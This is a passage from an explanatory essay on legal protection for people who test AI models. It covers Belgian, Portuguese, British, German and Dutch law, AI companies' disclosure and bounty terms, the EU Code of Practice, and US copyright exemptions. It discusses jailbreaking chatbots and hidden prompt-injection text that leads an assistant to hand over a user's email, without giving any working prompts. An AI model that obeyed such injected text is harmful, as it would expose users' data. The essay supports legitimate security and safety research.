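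Neither Belgium nor Portugal lets a tester sell the findings. In Belgium, a tester who finds a flaw and then asks the company for money loses the protection, but testers may accept a reward under a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* (2025) describes Portugal's exception for professional pay, which should protect a security firm's employee but probably not a freelancer who tests uninvited in the hope of a reward. Freelancers who join a company's bounty programme hardly need the statute, because the programme authorises their access.

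The Belgian agency also advises testers to identify themselves to the organisation during the research, for instance by adding an identifying header to their web traffic. With a hosted model, the tester's account already does this unless they registered under a false name.

### How far a test may go

Under the Belgian conditions, proportionate research can include entering a system without permission, copying or changing data, and possessing hacking tools, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. Research may go too far if it involves malware, phishing, password theft, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, or foreseeable damage. The agency presents both lists as guidance that depends on the context. Portugal includes its prohibitions in the conditions themselves, so a tester there who sent one phishing email would struggle to defend it as harmless.

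Both countries discourage social engineering, which normally means tricking people into giving up secrets or access. Some jailbreak prompts use similar tactics. For example, a tester may pose as a doctor or invent an emergency to get the model to comply. A court should probably not treat that as social engineering, because the tester deceives no human being. Test B is harder to classify. Hidden text that only the tester's own assistant reads deceives nobody, but hidden text in an email to a stranger closely resembles phishing, even if a machine opens the email.

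Belgium also forbids a tester from going further than a small demonstration if that is enough. This limit makes sense for an unprotected database, where a single query can prove the flaw. A language model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so a tester needs repeated trials to show that the flaw exists, and perhaps hundreds to show how often it appears. Trials that show the flaw exists fit a rule that allows whatever is necessary to verify a vulnerability. Measuring the failure rate may go beyond that rule, although the rate is often what a provider most needs to know. Recording why each batch of prompts was necessary could help a tester stay protected.

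### Reporting and publication

Belgium's 24-hour deadline for the first notice starts when the tester should reasonably have known of a potential vulnerability, after a reasonable period to investigate and validate it. That leaves an AI tester some time to repeat a jailbreak before reporting it. The first notice identifies the system and briefly describes the flaw. The full report, due within 72 hours, gives the steps to reproduce it. Both go to the organisation responsible and to the agency. One notice can cover several flaws in the same organisation's systems, but each organisation needs its own notice, so a tester whose attack works on five companies' models must send five.

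Portugal sets no deadline in hours for reporting. Accounts differ on who must receive the report, so a careful tester will notify everyone they name. Woolslayer's HackerOne post *A Safer Future for Security Research* (2025) lists the system's owner, the data holder and the national cybersecurity authority. Hackread replaces the data holder with the data protection regulator, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* mentions only the owner and the regulator.

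Belgian testers may not publish details that identify the organisation, the system or the specific flaw until the agency agrees, though they can discuss a type of vulnerability in general terms. To publish more, they must make a formal request, and the agency then consults them and the organisation. It weighs the severity of the flaw, how important the organisation is, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, and whether a fix is in place. If the agency has not refused within 90 days, they may publish.

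This rule gives a security agency a say over academic work on AI models. A researcher whose paper names a chatbot and prints the prompts that bypass its safeguards would need consent or have to wait three months before publishing, and could not share the details with outside colleagues in the meantime. Portugal requires testers to keep the data confidential throughout the process.

### One missed condition

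In Belgium a tester who misses a deadline loses the protection, even if the report is helpful. The agency's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* confirms that testers must meet all the conditions to benefit. A late reporter can still rely on the organisation's own disclosure policy, if it has one and the tester followed it. Otherwise the ordinary criminal and civil law applies, though a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence and might decide not to bring a case.

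A tester who reports late may still be worse off than before reporting, having told a public authority in writing about an intrusion. The agency reviews whether testers met the conditions, together with the public prosecutor's office where appropriate, but the judicial authorities make the final decision. The Belgian scheme therefore still protects testers only after the fact. Testers can report anonymously or ask the agency to keep their identity confidential, which it promises to do if they meet the conditions.

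To qualify in Belgium, testers need a written agreement before they examine the systems of the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the police, the courts or the most sensitive nuclear sites. Testing a public body's chatbot that runs on police systems, for example, would require such an agreement.

Personal data creates a further risk in both countries. A Belgian tester who comes across it becomes responsible for it under EU data protection law, and must keep as little as possible, store it securely and delete it afterwards. In Portugal, one condition of the exemption is that testers respect protected personal data. If a chatbot unexpectedly outputs somebody's address from its training data, a Portuguese tester's exemption could be at risk, though a court might reasonably blame the provider instead.

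### Britain's promised defence

Britain has not yet changed the Computer Misuse Act. A government review began in 2021, and on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to add a statutory defence for researchers who met "certain safeguards". As Woolslayer explains, a researcher with such a defence could avoid conviction at trial even if the prosecution proved unauthorised access.

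Parliament had several chances to move faster. In *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* (2026), the peer Chris Holmes described how a group of colleagues proposed adding a defence to the Crime and Policing Bill. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause in the cyber security and resilience bill that would have required ministers to review within a year whether a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). When an MP asked that month whether the defence would cover people who study attackers' activity, Jarvis referred to the continuing review (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026).

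The government finally promised legislation in the King's Speech on 13 May. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the reform would come alongside new police powers. Ministers published no draft at the time and expected to introduce the bill later in the year, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. The similarly named National Security (State Threats) Bill reached Parliament on 9 June, but it concerns organisations that work for foreign powers, according to Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026). As of late 2026, the government has promised the defence but not enacted it.

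The likely terms of the UK's planned defence disappointed many researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before checking that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold, or roughly 0.4% of the industry's workforce. They would have to run the tests personally, and the plans did not address tests carried out by an AI agent.

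A defence like that would be almost useless for testing AI models. Scanning means looking from outside for unsecured entry points and known weaknesses, whereas Tests A and B require the tester to interact with the model and see what it does. Most academics who study chatbots have no reason to seek accreditation as security professionals, and a foreign doctoral student at a British university could not qualify.

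Jen Ellis, a consultant who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wants courts to look at conduct instead. Under its proposed defence, courts would consider whether the benefits outweighed the possible harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risk, and what the researcher intended, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). This would suit AI testing much better because it doesn't depend on a particular technique, but testers would be less sure in advance how a court would rule.

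The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry figures reply that the United States, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have looser rules and have reported no trouble prosecuting hackers. This offers some reassurance, although the people making the argument want the change. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal, so the final text may be broader.

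### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's justice ministry proposed a draft law in November 2024 that would have narrowed the offence itself. Access would not have counted as unauthorised if it was necessary to find a security flaw and the tester intended to report the flaw to the system's operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office. This would have been more forgiving than Belgium's scheme, because a tester who intended to report would not have lost protection for reporting late.

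The draft did not become law. In August 2026 the professional society of German computer scientists was still calling for changes to the law in a white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* by Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026). CyberUp's report, by contrast, counts Germany among the countries that already protect researchers. The white paper treats trade-secret and copyright law as part of the problem, along with the hacking offences, so amending the criminal code alone would leave testers open to some lawsuits. In its announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, the society also asks for better treatment of volunteer researchers.

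The Netherlands relies mainly on its prosecutors, who follow guidance from 2013. They ask whether a hacker served an important public interest, acted proportionately and had no less intrusive option. Dutch courts weigh similar questions. The researcher Victor Gevers logged in to Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password. In December 2020 prosecutors decided not to charge him, accepting that he had acted as an ethical hacker. A Belgian tester who did what Gevers did would have had to explain why password guessing was not among the excessive methods on the agency's list.

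### Is a jailbreak a "vulnerability"?

Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in an information technology product or service that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A hosted chatbot easily counts as such a service, because the definition includes any service that mainly processes information over a network. A downloaded model is probably a product once somebody installs it as part of a system. The difficult term is "cyber threat", which EU law defines more broadly than hacking into a network, as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or adversely affect their users or other people.

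The hidden text in Test B is the easiest case. If it makes an assistant hand over somebody's email, an attacker can exploit the flaw to harm the user. The jailbreak in Test A is less clear. If a prompt gets a chatbot to write working malware, the tester can argue that the weakness fits the EU definition because criminals could exploit it to harm other people. A prosecutor could answer that the chatbot's own security is intact, since nobody has entered a closed system or disrupted the service. The tester's reading is closer to the words of the definition, but a judge might hesitate to apply a network-security law so broadly. The tester would have a much weaker case if the jailbreak produced only an insult.

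The European laws almost certainly don't cover testing for biased answers to ordinary questions. A hiring model that ranks women lower harms them without anyone exploiting a flaw. Portugal's law is stricter still, because the tester must aim to improve cybersecurity, which is not the purpose of a bias audit. HackerOne's complaint that the US policy protects the search for security flaws and little else therefore applies to the European laws too.

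As in the United States, the gap matters mainly to auditors who go beyond what an ordinary account allows, since a conventional penetration tester could do the same and claim the safe harbour. The Belgian agency points out that researchers who commit no offence don't necessarily need the protection.

Location may be a bigger obstacle than the definition. Belgian law protects research on products, systems and networks located in Belgium, wherever their owner is headquartered. If a system is wholly or partly abroad, Belgian law gives no protection against the other country's law. Most leading chatbots come from American companies, and a user typically can't tell which data centre answered a prompt. A Belgian who tests one of these chatbots may therefore meet every condition, yet their legal position may still depend on the CFAA and American prosecutors. Tests on a model that a Belgian hospital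 or bank runs on its own servers fit the scheme much better.

Neither law covers Test C. Belgium's protection applies to a fixed list of offences, mainly hacking, interception and breach of secrecy. The list does not include making sexual images of children. Portugal's protection applies only to illegal access and interception. Neither law stops a provider from closing a tester's account, either.

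### Statute or prosecution policy

A statute can help a defendant in court, whereas a prosecution policy, like the one in the United States, helps only if the prosecutor follows it. A statute also lasts until legislators repeal it. Belgium's statute protects testers from civil claims too, which no prosecutor can prevent. Woolslayer adds that a statute can protect testers from parties that never agreed to a company's safe harbour, such as the second firm in Test B.

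Informal reassurance is a poor substitute for legal protection. The Record reported that a British researcher whose company works with the police told a senior officer about having accessed a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can buy professional insurance or instruct staff on that basis. Worry about the law seems to be common. Written evidence to the UK Parliament that argues for reform cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of cyber threat researchers worried about breaching the Act by accident.

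A statute with fixed conditions can be harsher than a sensible prosecutor. Dutch prosecutors have room to excuse an unusual method or a late report, whereas Belgium's deadlines are fixed. Statutory conditions are also harder to update. Parliament would have to amend Britain's reported requirement of personal testing to accommodate AI agents, while a prosecution service could change its guidance in weeks.

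Joana Bernardo of the Portuguese law firm VdA has the opposite worry, that the conditions are too easy to claim. She warns that intruders need only say they were looking for flaws, which could encourage break-ins and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for damage. VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that her colleague Inês Antas de Barros accepts the law's aim but wants courts to interpret it cautiously. Bernardo's objection is a good one against the condition about purpose, since anyone can profess good intentions, but it is weaker against the other conditions, because a thief who has not told the owner, or who has sold the data, cannot qualify by claiming good intentions later.

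Much then depends on who has to prove what. In Belgium, once a defendant makes a justification credible, the prosecution generally has to disprove it. English law lets Parliament put the burden of proof on either side. If defendants must prove good faith, they will usually have to show that it is more likely than not. If they need only produce some evidence of it, prosecutors will have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. For an independent tester without a lawyer, that choice could matter as much as the list of permitted methods.

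Either way, the tester needs records. The Belgian agency recommends logging each action and sending the logs with the report, and it lets testers keep data for longer if legal proceedings are under way. Portugal's 10-day deletion rule can conflict with this need, because a chatbot's outputs during a test may be both data the tester has to erase and the best evidence that the test was proportionate.

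## What can an AI company promise a tester, and what can it not?

A company that runs a chatbot can give testers permission to jailbreak it and can keep their accounts open. Lawmakers and prosecutors have done neither, so for Test A the company's promises may matter more than any statute or charging policy.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit voluntarily to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under Section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbade the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

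The technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even research that hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent reviewers, hear appeals against suspension, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to them, report flaws promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The protection would extend to every kind of output the usage policy bans, including hate speech and misinformation, and so would avoid the gap in the 2022 prosecution policy.

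A company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways of sorting them. Universities, nonprofits or government bodies could vet researchers beforehand, perhaps through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares AI resources with researchers. Each institution would choose its researchers, have its own traceable access keys, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Companies unwilling to let outsiders help decide who gets access could instead run an appeals process, with published criteria and reasons for each outcome. Appeals would probably help an artist with no university post, like the one Midjourney kept suspending, more than vetting by institutions would.

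"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" found that the policies of seven AI developers fell well short of the protections it proposed. It found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules. Most existing safe harbours covered traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the same researchers named two partial exceptions. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers properly disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers thought it was still unclear which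 activities this protected.

In July 2023, several leading AI developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that few had kept the pledge. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

AI companies have started paying for more kinds of flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to June, credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers, though no company scored above a C+ in that category. But a bounty pays only for certain findings, and does not by itself protect a tester whose work falls outside its scope.

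### HackerOne's standard wording

The closest current equivalent to the 2024 legal commitment is a template that any company can adopt. HackerOne (2026) announced this template, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January as a companion to an earlier statement for ordinary security research. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but does not name any company that had adopted the template.

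HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which clearly includes jailbreaks and searches for biased answers. It omits the word "solely", which could exclude journalists and others with a second motive under the US policy. But researchers must use their results mainly to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who audits a hiring model does so mainly to benefit job applicants, who never use it. A company could use this wording to deny the auditor protection, though it would look petty.

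A company that adopts the safe harbour declares that research within its definition is "authorized activity". It also promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical measures that protect the system. These commitments address both the CFAA and Section 1201. "Report" presumably includes complaining to the police.

Relief from the terms of service is narrower. The company exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any restriction that would interfere with it. That removes the most obvious ground for closing an account, but the company doesn't promise to leave the account open, hear an appeal or reinstate anyone. Automated abuse detection can't identify which users are doing research, so a tester with the company's full permission could still lose access. HackerOne adopted much of the legal part of the 2024 proposal but left out most of the technical part.

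If a third party sues a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. A letter saying so would be useful evidence, but it would not pay the researcher's legal fees.

The promise applies only to research on AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports it while the programme is active. It does not cover a tester who publishes without reporting or, on a strict reading, one who finds nothing and tells nobody, which is a good reason to report unsuccessful tests too. HackerOne lists conduct that may fall outside good faith, such as withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, or copying a system to build a competitor.

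In its guidance to customers, HackerOne argues that a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith or withdraw protection retroactively, and that the two sides should look to common best practice if they disagree. The statement that companies adopt includes none of this, and HackerOne does not appoint anyone to settle disputes. The statement is still better than a clause giving the company sole discretion, because a court could interpret the definition of good-faith research for itself.

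New programmes get the older security statement by default, but companies must choose to switch on the AI statement. Once it is on, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which makes a quiet withdrawal less likely. Adopting the statement does not change the list of systems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main model off the list. A tester should check the list first.

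### What four developers' own terms allow

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in its websites and applications. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of the models' answers. In the same document, Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks, asks for enough detail to reproduce them, and gives an email address. But its promise not to sue covers research that follows the policy, and the policy excludes Test A.

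Even for research its policy covers, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, though it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the rules. Testers must not attack accounts other than their own, go further than necessary to prove a flaw, or disclose the flaw until they have written notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving that notice.

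OpenAI separates security flaws from misbehaving models in much the same way. In its policy on which flaws qualify for the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, it excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels for AI safety issues. One such channel is its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards reports of some kinds of harmful behaviour. A jailbreak that only makes the model rude, or produces information easily found with a search engine, does not qualify. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

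Testers who are ineligible for a reward can still be protected, and OpenAI's 2024 extension for academic safety research may help those at universities. A tester who wants to be sure can ask first, since OpenAI says its disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation. OpenAI's bounty rules in July 2024 required testers to use only their own accounts and to keep details confidential until its security team allowed their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. That target gave testers some guidance, but a researcher with a conference deadline still depended on the company to allow release in time.

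Google and Meta are harder to compare, because the best evidence on their terms dates from 2024. At that time, both paid for reports of security flaws and gave security researchers some legal protection, but their terms prohibited many of the jailbreaks and other exploits that outside testers had published. Meta alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and it could revoke a researcher's right to use its models, even the downloadable ones. Meta has since added bounties for catastrophic risks, but these don't show that it has given up that discretion.

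### Vetted access

Companies also invite testers individually. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers who apply to join. Johnson reports that OpenAI commissions each piece of work and decides who gets it. Some members do as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a programme on safety and misuse. OpenAI also occasionally runs private bounties on particular dangers, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* gives the example of biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

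An invited tester knows whether a jailbreak is allowed. In that respect an invitation resembles a named authorisation from a public authority, except that a company can only relax its own rules and give up its own claims. The invitation also sets in advance what the tester may study. A tester hired by OpenAI to look for biological risks has no permission to study how ChatGPT talks to teenagers.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that access programmes often did not tell applicants they had been turned down, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. This came from informal conversations among people already working in the field. They said the problems could be partly explained without bias, because companies had many applications and few staff to read them.

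### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The European Union has gone further than any of these companies' own policies, though only for some testers. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on testers, and Meta is not on the list.

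Under that chapter, companies must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to their most advanced models after release. This includes the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An ordinary account could never give Test A access to that last version. With it, an evaluator can find out what the model can do once somebody has defeated its filters, without having to defeat them. Companies need not provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

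A signatory also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. That covers both lawsuits and suspended accounts, which makes it the closest thing in force to the double commitment that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Evaluators keep the protection if they meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission.
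2. They do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across it they keep only what is necessary and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

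Under the procedure, a company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the danger. Thirty business days is about six weeks, or about half of Belgium's 90 days. Companies also may not train their models on evaluators' prompts and results without permission.

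The promise's weak point is that it covers only "evaluators" the company has chosen, not an uninvited tester with an ordinary account. The company must publish its selection criteria, but it applies them itself, and the Code gives rejected applicants no right of appeal. Evaluators' access is also tied to systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and mass manipulation. A company can identify other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but a researcher who wants to measure everyday bias may find that no signatory will accept the project.

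Under separate rules for assessment before a model's release, companies must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or they cannot find anyone suitable after an early search. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for the evaluation. The ban on retaliation appears only in the rules on testing after release, so evaluators who work before release would want the same promise in their contracts.

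Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy fits poorly with this, because it excludes model testing and sets no limit on delay. Anthropic updated the policy five months before the Code appeared, and may handle selected evaluators under a separate procedure. For everyone else, the older terms are still the published ones.

| Terms | Jailbreaks | Tester's account | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Covered | Reasonable efforts not to penalise; appeal and reinstatement | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
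| HackerOne's statement | Covered | Limited relief from the terms; no promise to keep it open | No timetable, but the tester must report to the company |
| OpenAI | Ineligible for a reward if the result is trivial; otherwise case by case | Testers must use their own (2024 rules) | When OpenAI allows it, with an aim of 90 days (2024 rules) |
| Anthropic | Reports welcome, testing outside the policy | No promise | After written notice from Anthropic |
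| EU Code of Practice | Covered for chosen evaluators of systemic risks | No "technical retaliation" | Company can delay it for 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases |

### What the promise does in law

Consent is the most valuable thing a company can give a tester. The CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act both punish unauthorised access, so a tester who stays within the system owner's clear permission has a strong answer to that charge. The company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but they would have to prove that the access was unauthorised, and the company's consent makes that harder.

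The exact wording of a company's promise matters. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises not to pursue or report good-faith researchers and says it considers their work "authorized" under the CFAA and copyright law. IBM uses similar language but excludes methods such as phishing, attacks that overload a service, and tests that extract data. Anthropic promises only not to "pursue any legal action". A prosecutor could argue that this promise does not make the access authorised. That argument would look weak against a tester who stayed within the policy, since Anthropic asks the public for such reports, but HackerOne's wording rules it out.

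Anthropic also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws. Read strictly, that condition is circular, because the policy is supposed to reassure people who fear that a test might violate the CFAA, yet anyone who does violate it loses the reassurance. A company that declares the research authorised avoids this problem, because authorised access isn't an offence.

If the company sued a tester despite its promise, the tester could cite the promise as permission, or argue that a court should not let the company go back on a promise the tester had relied on. American and English law both recognise the second argument, known as estoppel, but it depends heavily on the facts, and the tester would have to show that they read the policy and stayed within it. Saving a dated copy of the policy before testing would help them show this.

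Policies can also change halfway through a project. Anthropic may revise its policy at any time, and keeps the old terms only for vulnerabilities that a tester disclosed before the change. The new terms could therefore apply to a researcher who has finished testing but not yet reported. HackerOne's view is that companies should not remove protection retroactively. That is the better rule, and a court might well reach the same result through estoppel.

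### What lies beyond the company's power

The legal safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues would protect researchers from civil claims but not from criminal charges. A company can promise not to complain to the police, as GitHub does, but prosecutors can bring a case without a complaint. The company's consent will usually defeat a charge of unauthorised access, but it doesn't protect the tester from charges for offences that don't depend on access.

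Illegal images are the clearest example. No company can license Test C, and an AI provider might have to report it, because US law requires many online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover. That duty would override any promise not to report researchers. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments create safe harbours for this kind of testing, by statute if necessary.

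Other firms also keep their own rights. HackerOne's statement warns that a company adopting it cannot authorise research on anyone else's systems. Anthropic's policy excludes third parties' systems even when they sit under an Anthropic web address. So in Test B, the firm that runs the shop or mailbox can still object. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank controls the website and customer records while the developer controls the model, so a careful tester needs permission from both. Neither can waive the privacy rights of a customer whose messages turn up in the results.

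A foreign court would probably accept the company's promise as evidence of consent, but would decide under its own law whether that consent was enough. A researcher in Munich who tests an American chatbot would need the promise to count as authorisation under German criminal law, whose treatment of researchers is still in dispute. Some people can't rely on the promise in any country. Anthropic's terms, for example, exclude anyone on a sanctions list and anyone living in a country under US sanctions.

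### Who chooses the testers

Critics object that a company which picks its own testers can avoid the awkward ones. At the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other groups said, "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." Longpre and colleagues compared this to financial auditing, where auditors have a known conflict of interest if their clients select them. Even companies acting in good faith will naturally invite people they know to study problems they already worry about, and outsiders have often found problems the companies missed.

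Open bounties draw on a wider group of testers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that many people already look for flaws and post them online for fun, and that ordinary users may accidentally find attacks that no specialist would have tried. But the company decides which flaws qualify, and OpenAI's bounty excludes most of what amateurs post.

AI companies say they can't tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one, because both type the same prompts. This argument has become stronger since 2024, as the models can now do more damage. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A criminal posing as a researcher, with unrestricted access to such a model, could do serious harm before anybody checked their credentials.

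Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour judged after the event doesn't help criminals, since anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would fail to qualify. This is convincing for the legal half of their proposal, because a thief isn't worried about breach of contract and gains nothing from a promise not to sue honest researchers. It is less convincing for account suspensions. A company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a user who seems to be extracting instructions for a weapon, and finding out six months later that the user was lying would be too late. They partly concede this, accepting that a company may need to review an exemption in advance, or at least when somebody complains of an unfair suspension.

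Independent vetting would address much of the concern about misuse, because a university that risked losing its access would have good reason to check its own people. But it would also bring back some of the original problem, since companies might accept only a few friendly institutions, as Longpre and colleagues warned, and an institution answerable for misuse might prefer dull projects to risky ones. Companies would find it harder to refuse independent appeals on safety grounds, because the account is already closed by the time anyone appeals, and the reviewer can ask for logs, a research plan and a named supervisor before reopening it.

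## How does a regulator exempt a whole class of testing in advance?

A public authority can lift a legal ban for everyone who fits a description, while a company can waive only its own claims. Every three years since 2000, the US Copyright Office has considered who should be exempt from the ban on breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 supporters of AI research asked for an exemption. The Office refused, but its reasons have probably helped testers more than the proposed wording would have.

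### The ban and the power to lift it

Congress added Section 1201 to copyright law in 1998, when it feared that people would spread perfect digital copies of films and music on a vast scale. The section bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, circumventing a measure means descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password fits this definition because the user must supply information to open the system.

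Computer programs are copyrighted works too, so the ban can apply to people with no interest in piracy, such as a farmer who gets past the lock on a tractor's software to repair the tractor. Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the statute, including one for security testing, which requires permission from whoever owns or operates the computer. For everything else, it created the three-yearly review as a "fail-safe", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The first review produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Office recommended more than two dozen.

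An exemption covers bypassing an access control. It cannot lift the separate ban on supplying tools for doing so, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). A researcher may therefore be free to bypass a control but not to distribute the program that does it, which is awkward in a field where people expect to publish their code.

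### What a petitioner has to prove

Anyone can file a petition. The Register of Copyrights gathers comments, holds hearings and writes a recommendation. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The Librarian of Congress makes the final decision. In 2024 the Librarian followed the Register's advice (Federal Register, 2024).

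The petitioner must show that the ban will, more likely than not, hinder lawful uses of a particular class of copyrighted works during the next three years. A petition can fail because the works are not under copyright, because the use infringes, or because something other than the ban prevents the use, so lifting the ban would change nothing.

The Register also weighs five factors set out in the statute:

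- how available copyrighted works are for use
- how available they are for nonprofit archives, preservation and education
- what the ban does to criticism, news reporting, teaching and research
- what circumvention would do to the market for the works
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate

The Register can narrow a class to match the evidence, for example by limiting it to certain uses or users. In 2021 the Office refused to extend an exemption for repairing consumer devices to commercial and industrial equipment, because the petitioners had offered too little evidence. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and iFixit, which publishes repair guides, tried again in 2024 with four examples: food equipment, construction machinery, industrial controllers and business computer systems. The Register thought these were too few to justify a class covering all commercial and industrial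 equipment. She recommended an exemption for food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, which lets people repair soft-serve ice cream machines.

### How the security research exemption reads

The exemption that matters most to testers allows circumvention of computer programs "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". The researcher must either have lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer, system or network. The definition of good-faith research closely matches the one the Justice Department borrowed for its charging policy, but it also protects copyright owners by barring anyone from using or keeping the findings in a way that makes infringement easier. The exemption gives researchers no defence under other laws, expressly including the CFAA.

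This exemption grew over several reviews. The 2015 version covered mainly consumer devices, cars, voting machines and medical implants. It also required researchers to comply with every other applicable law, so those who breached the CFAA would also have lost their protection under copyright law. In 2018 the Office dropped the list of devices. In 2021 it replaced the requirement about other laws with the present warning.

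The exemption applies unevenly to AI. Someone who buys a smart speaker and breaks the encryption on its software to find a security flaw has a good claim to it. Someone who types jailbreak prompts into a hosted chatbot has a weaker one, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider hasn't authorised the work. If the provider did authorise it, the researcher usually wouldn't need the exemption, since getting past a protection measure with the copyright owner's permission isn't circumvention. Authorisation is useful when the operator isn't the copyright owner. For example, a hospital that runs a vendor's diagnostic program on its own network can let a researcher examine it even if the vendor objects.

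Like the charging policy, the exemption covers only research into security flaws, so a researcher who breaks a lock on the diagnostic program to see whether it works less well for Black patients may not qualify.

### The 2024 petition and its opponents

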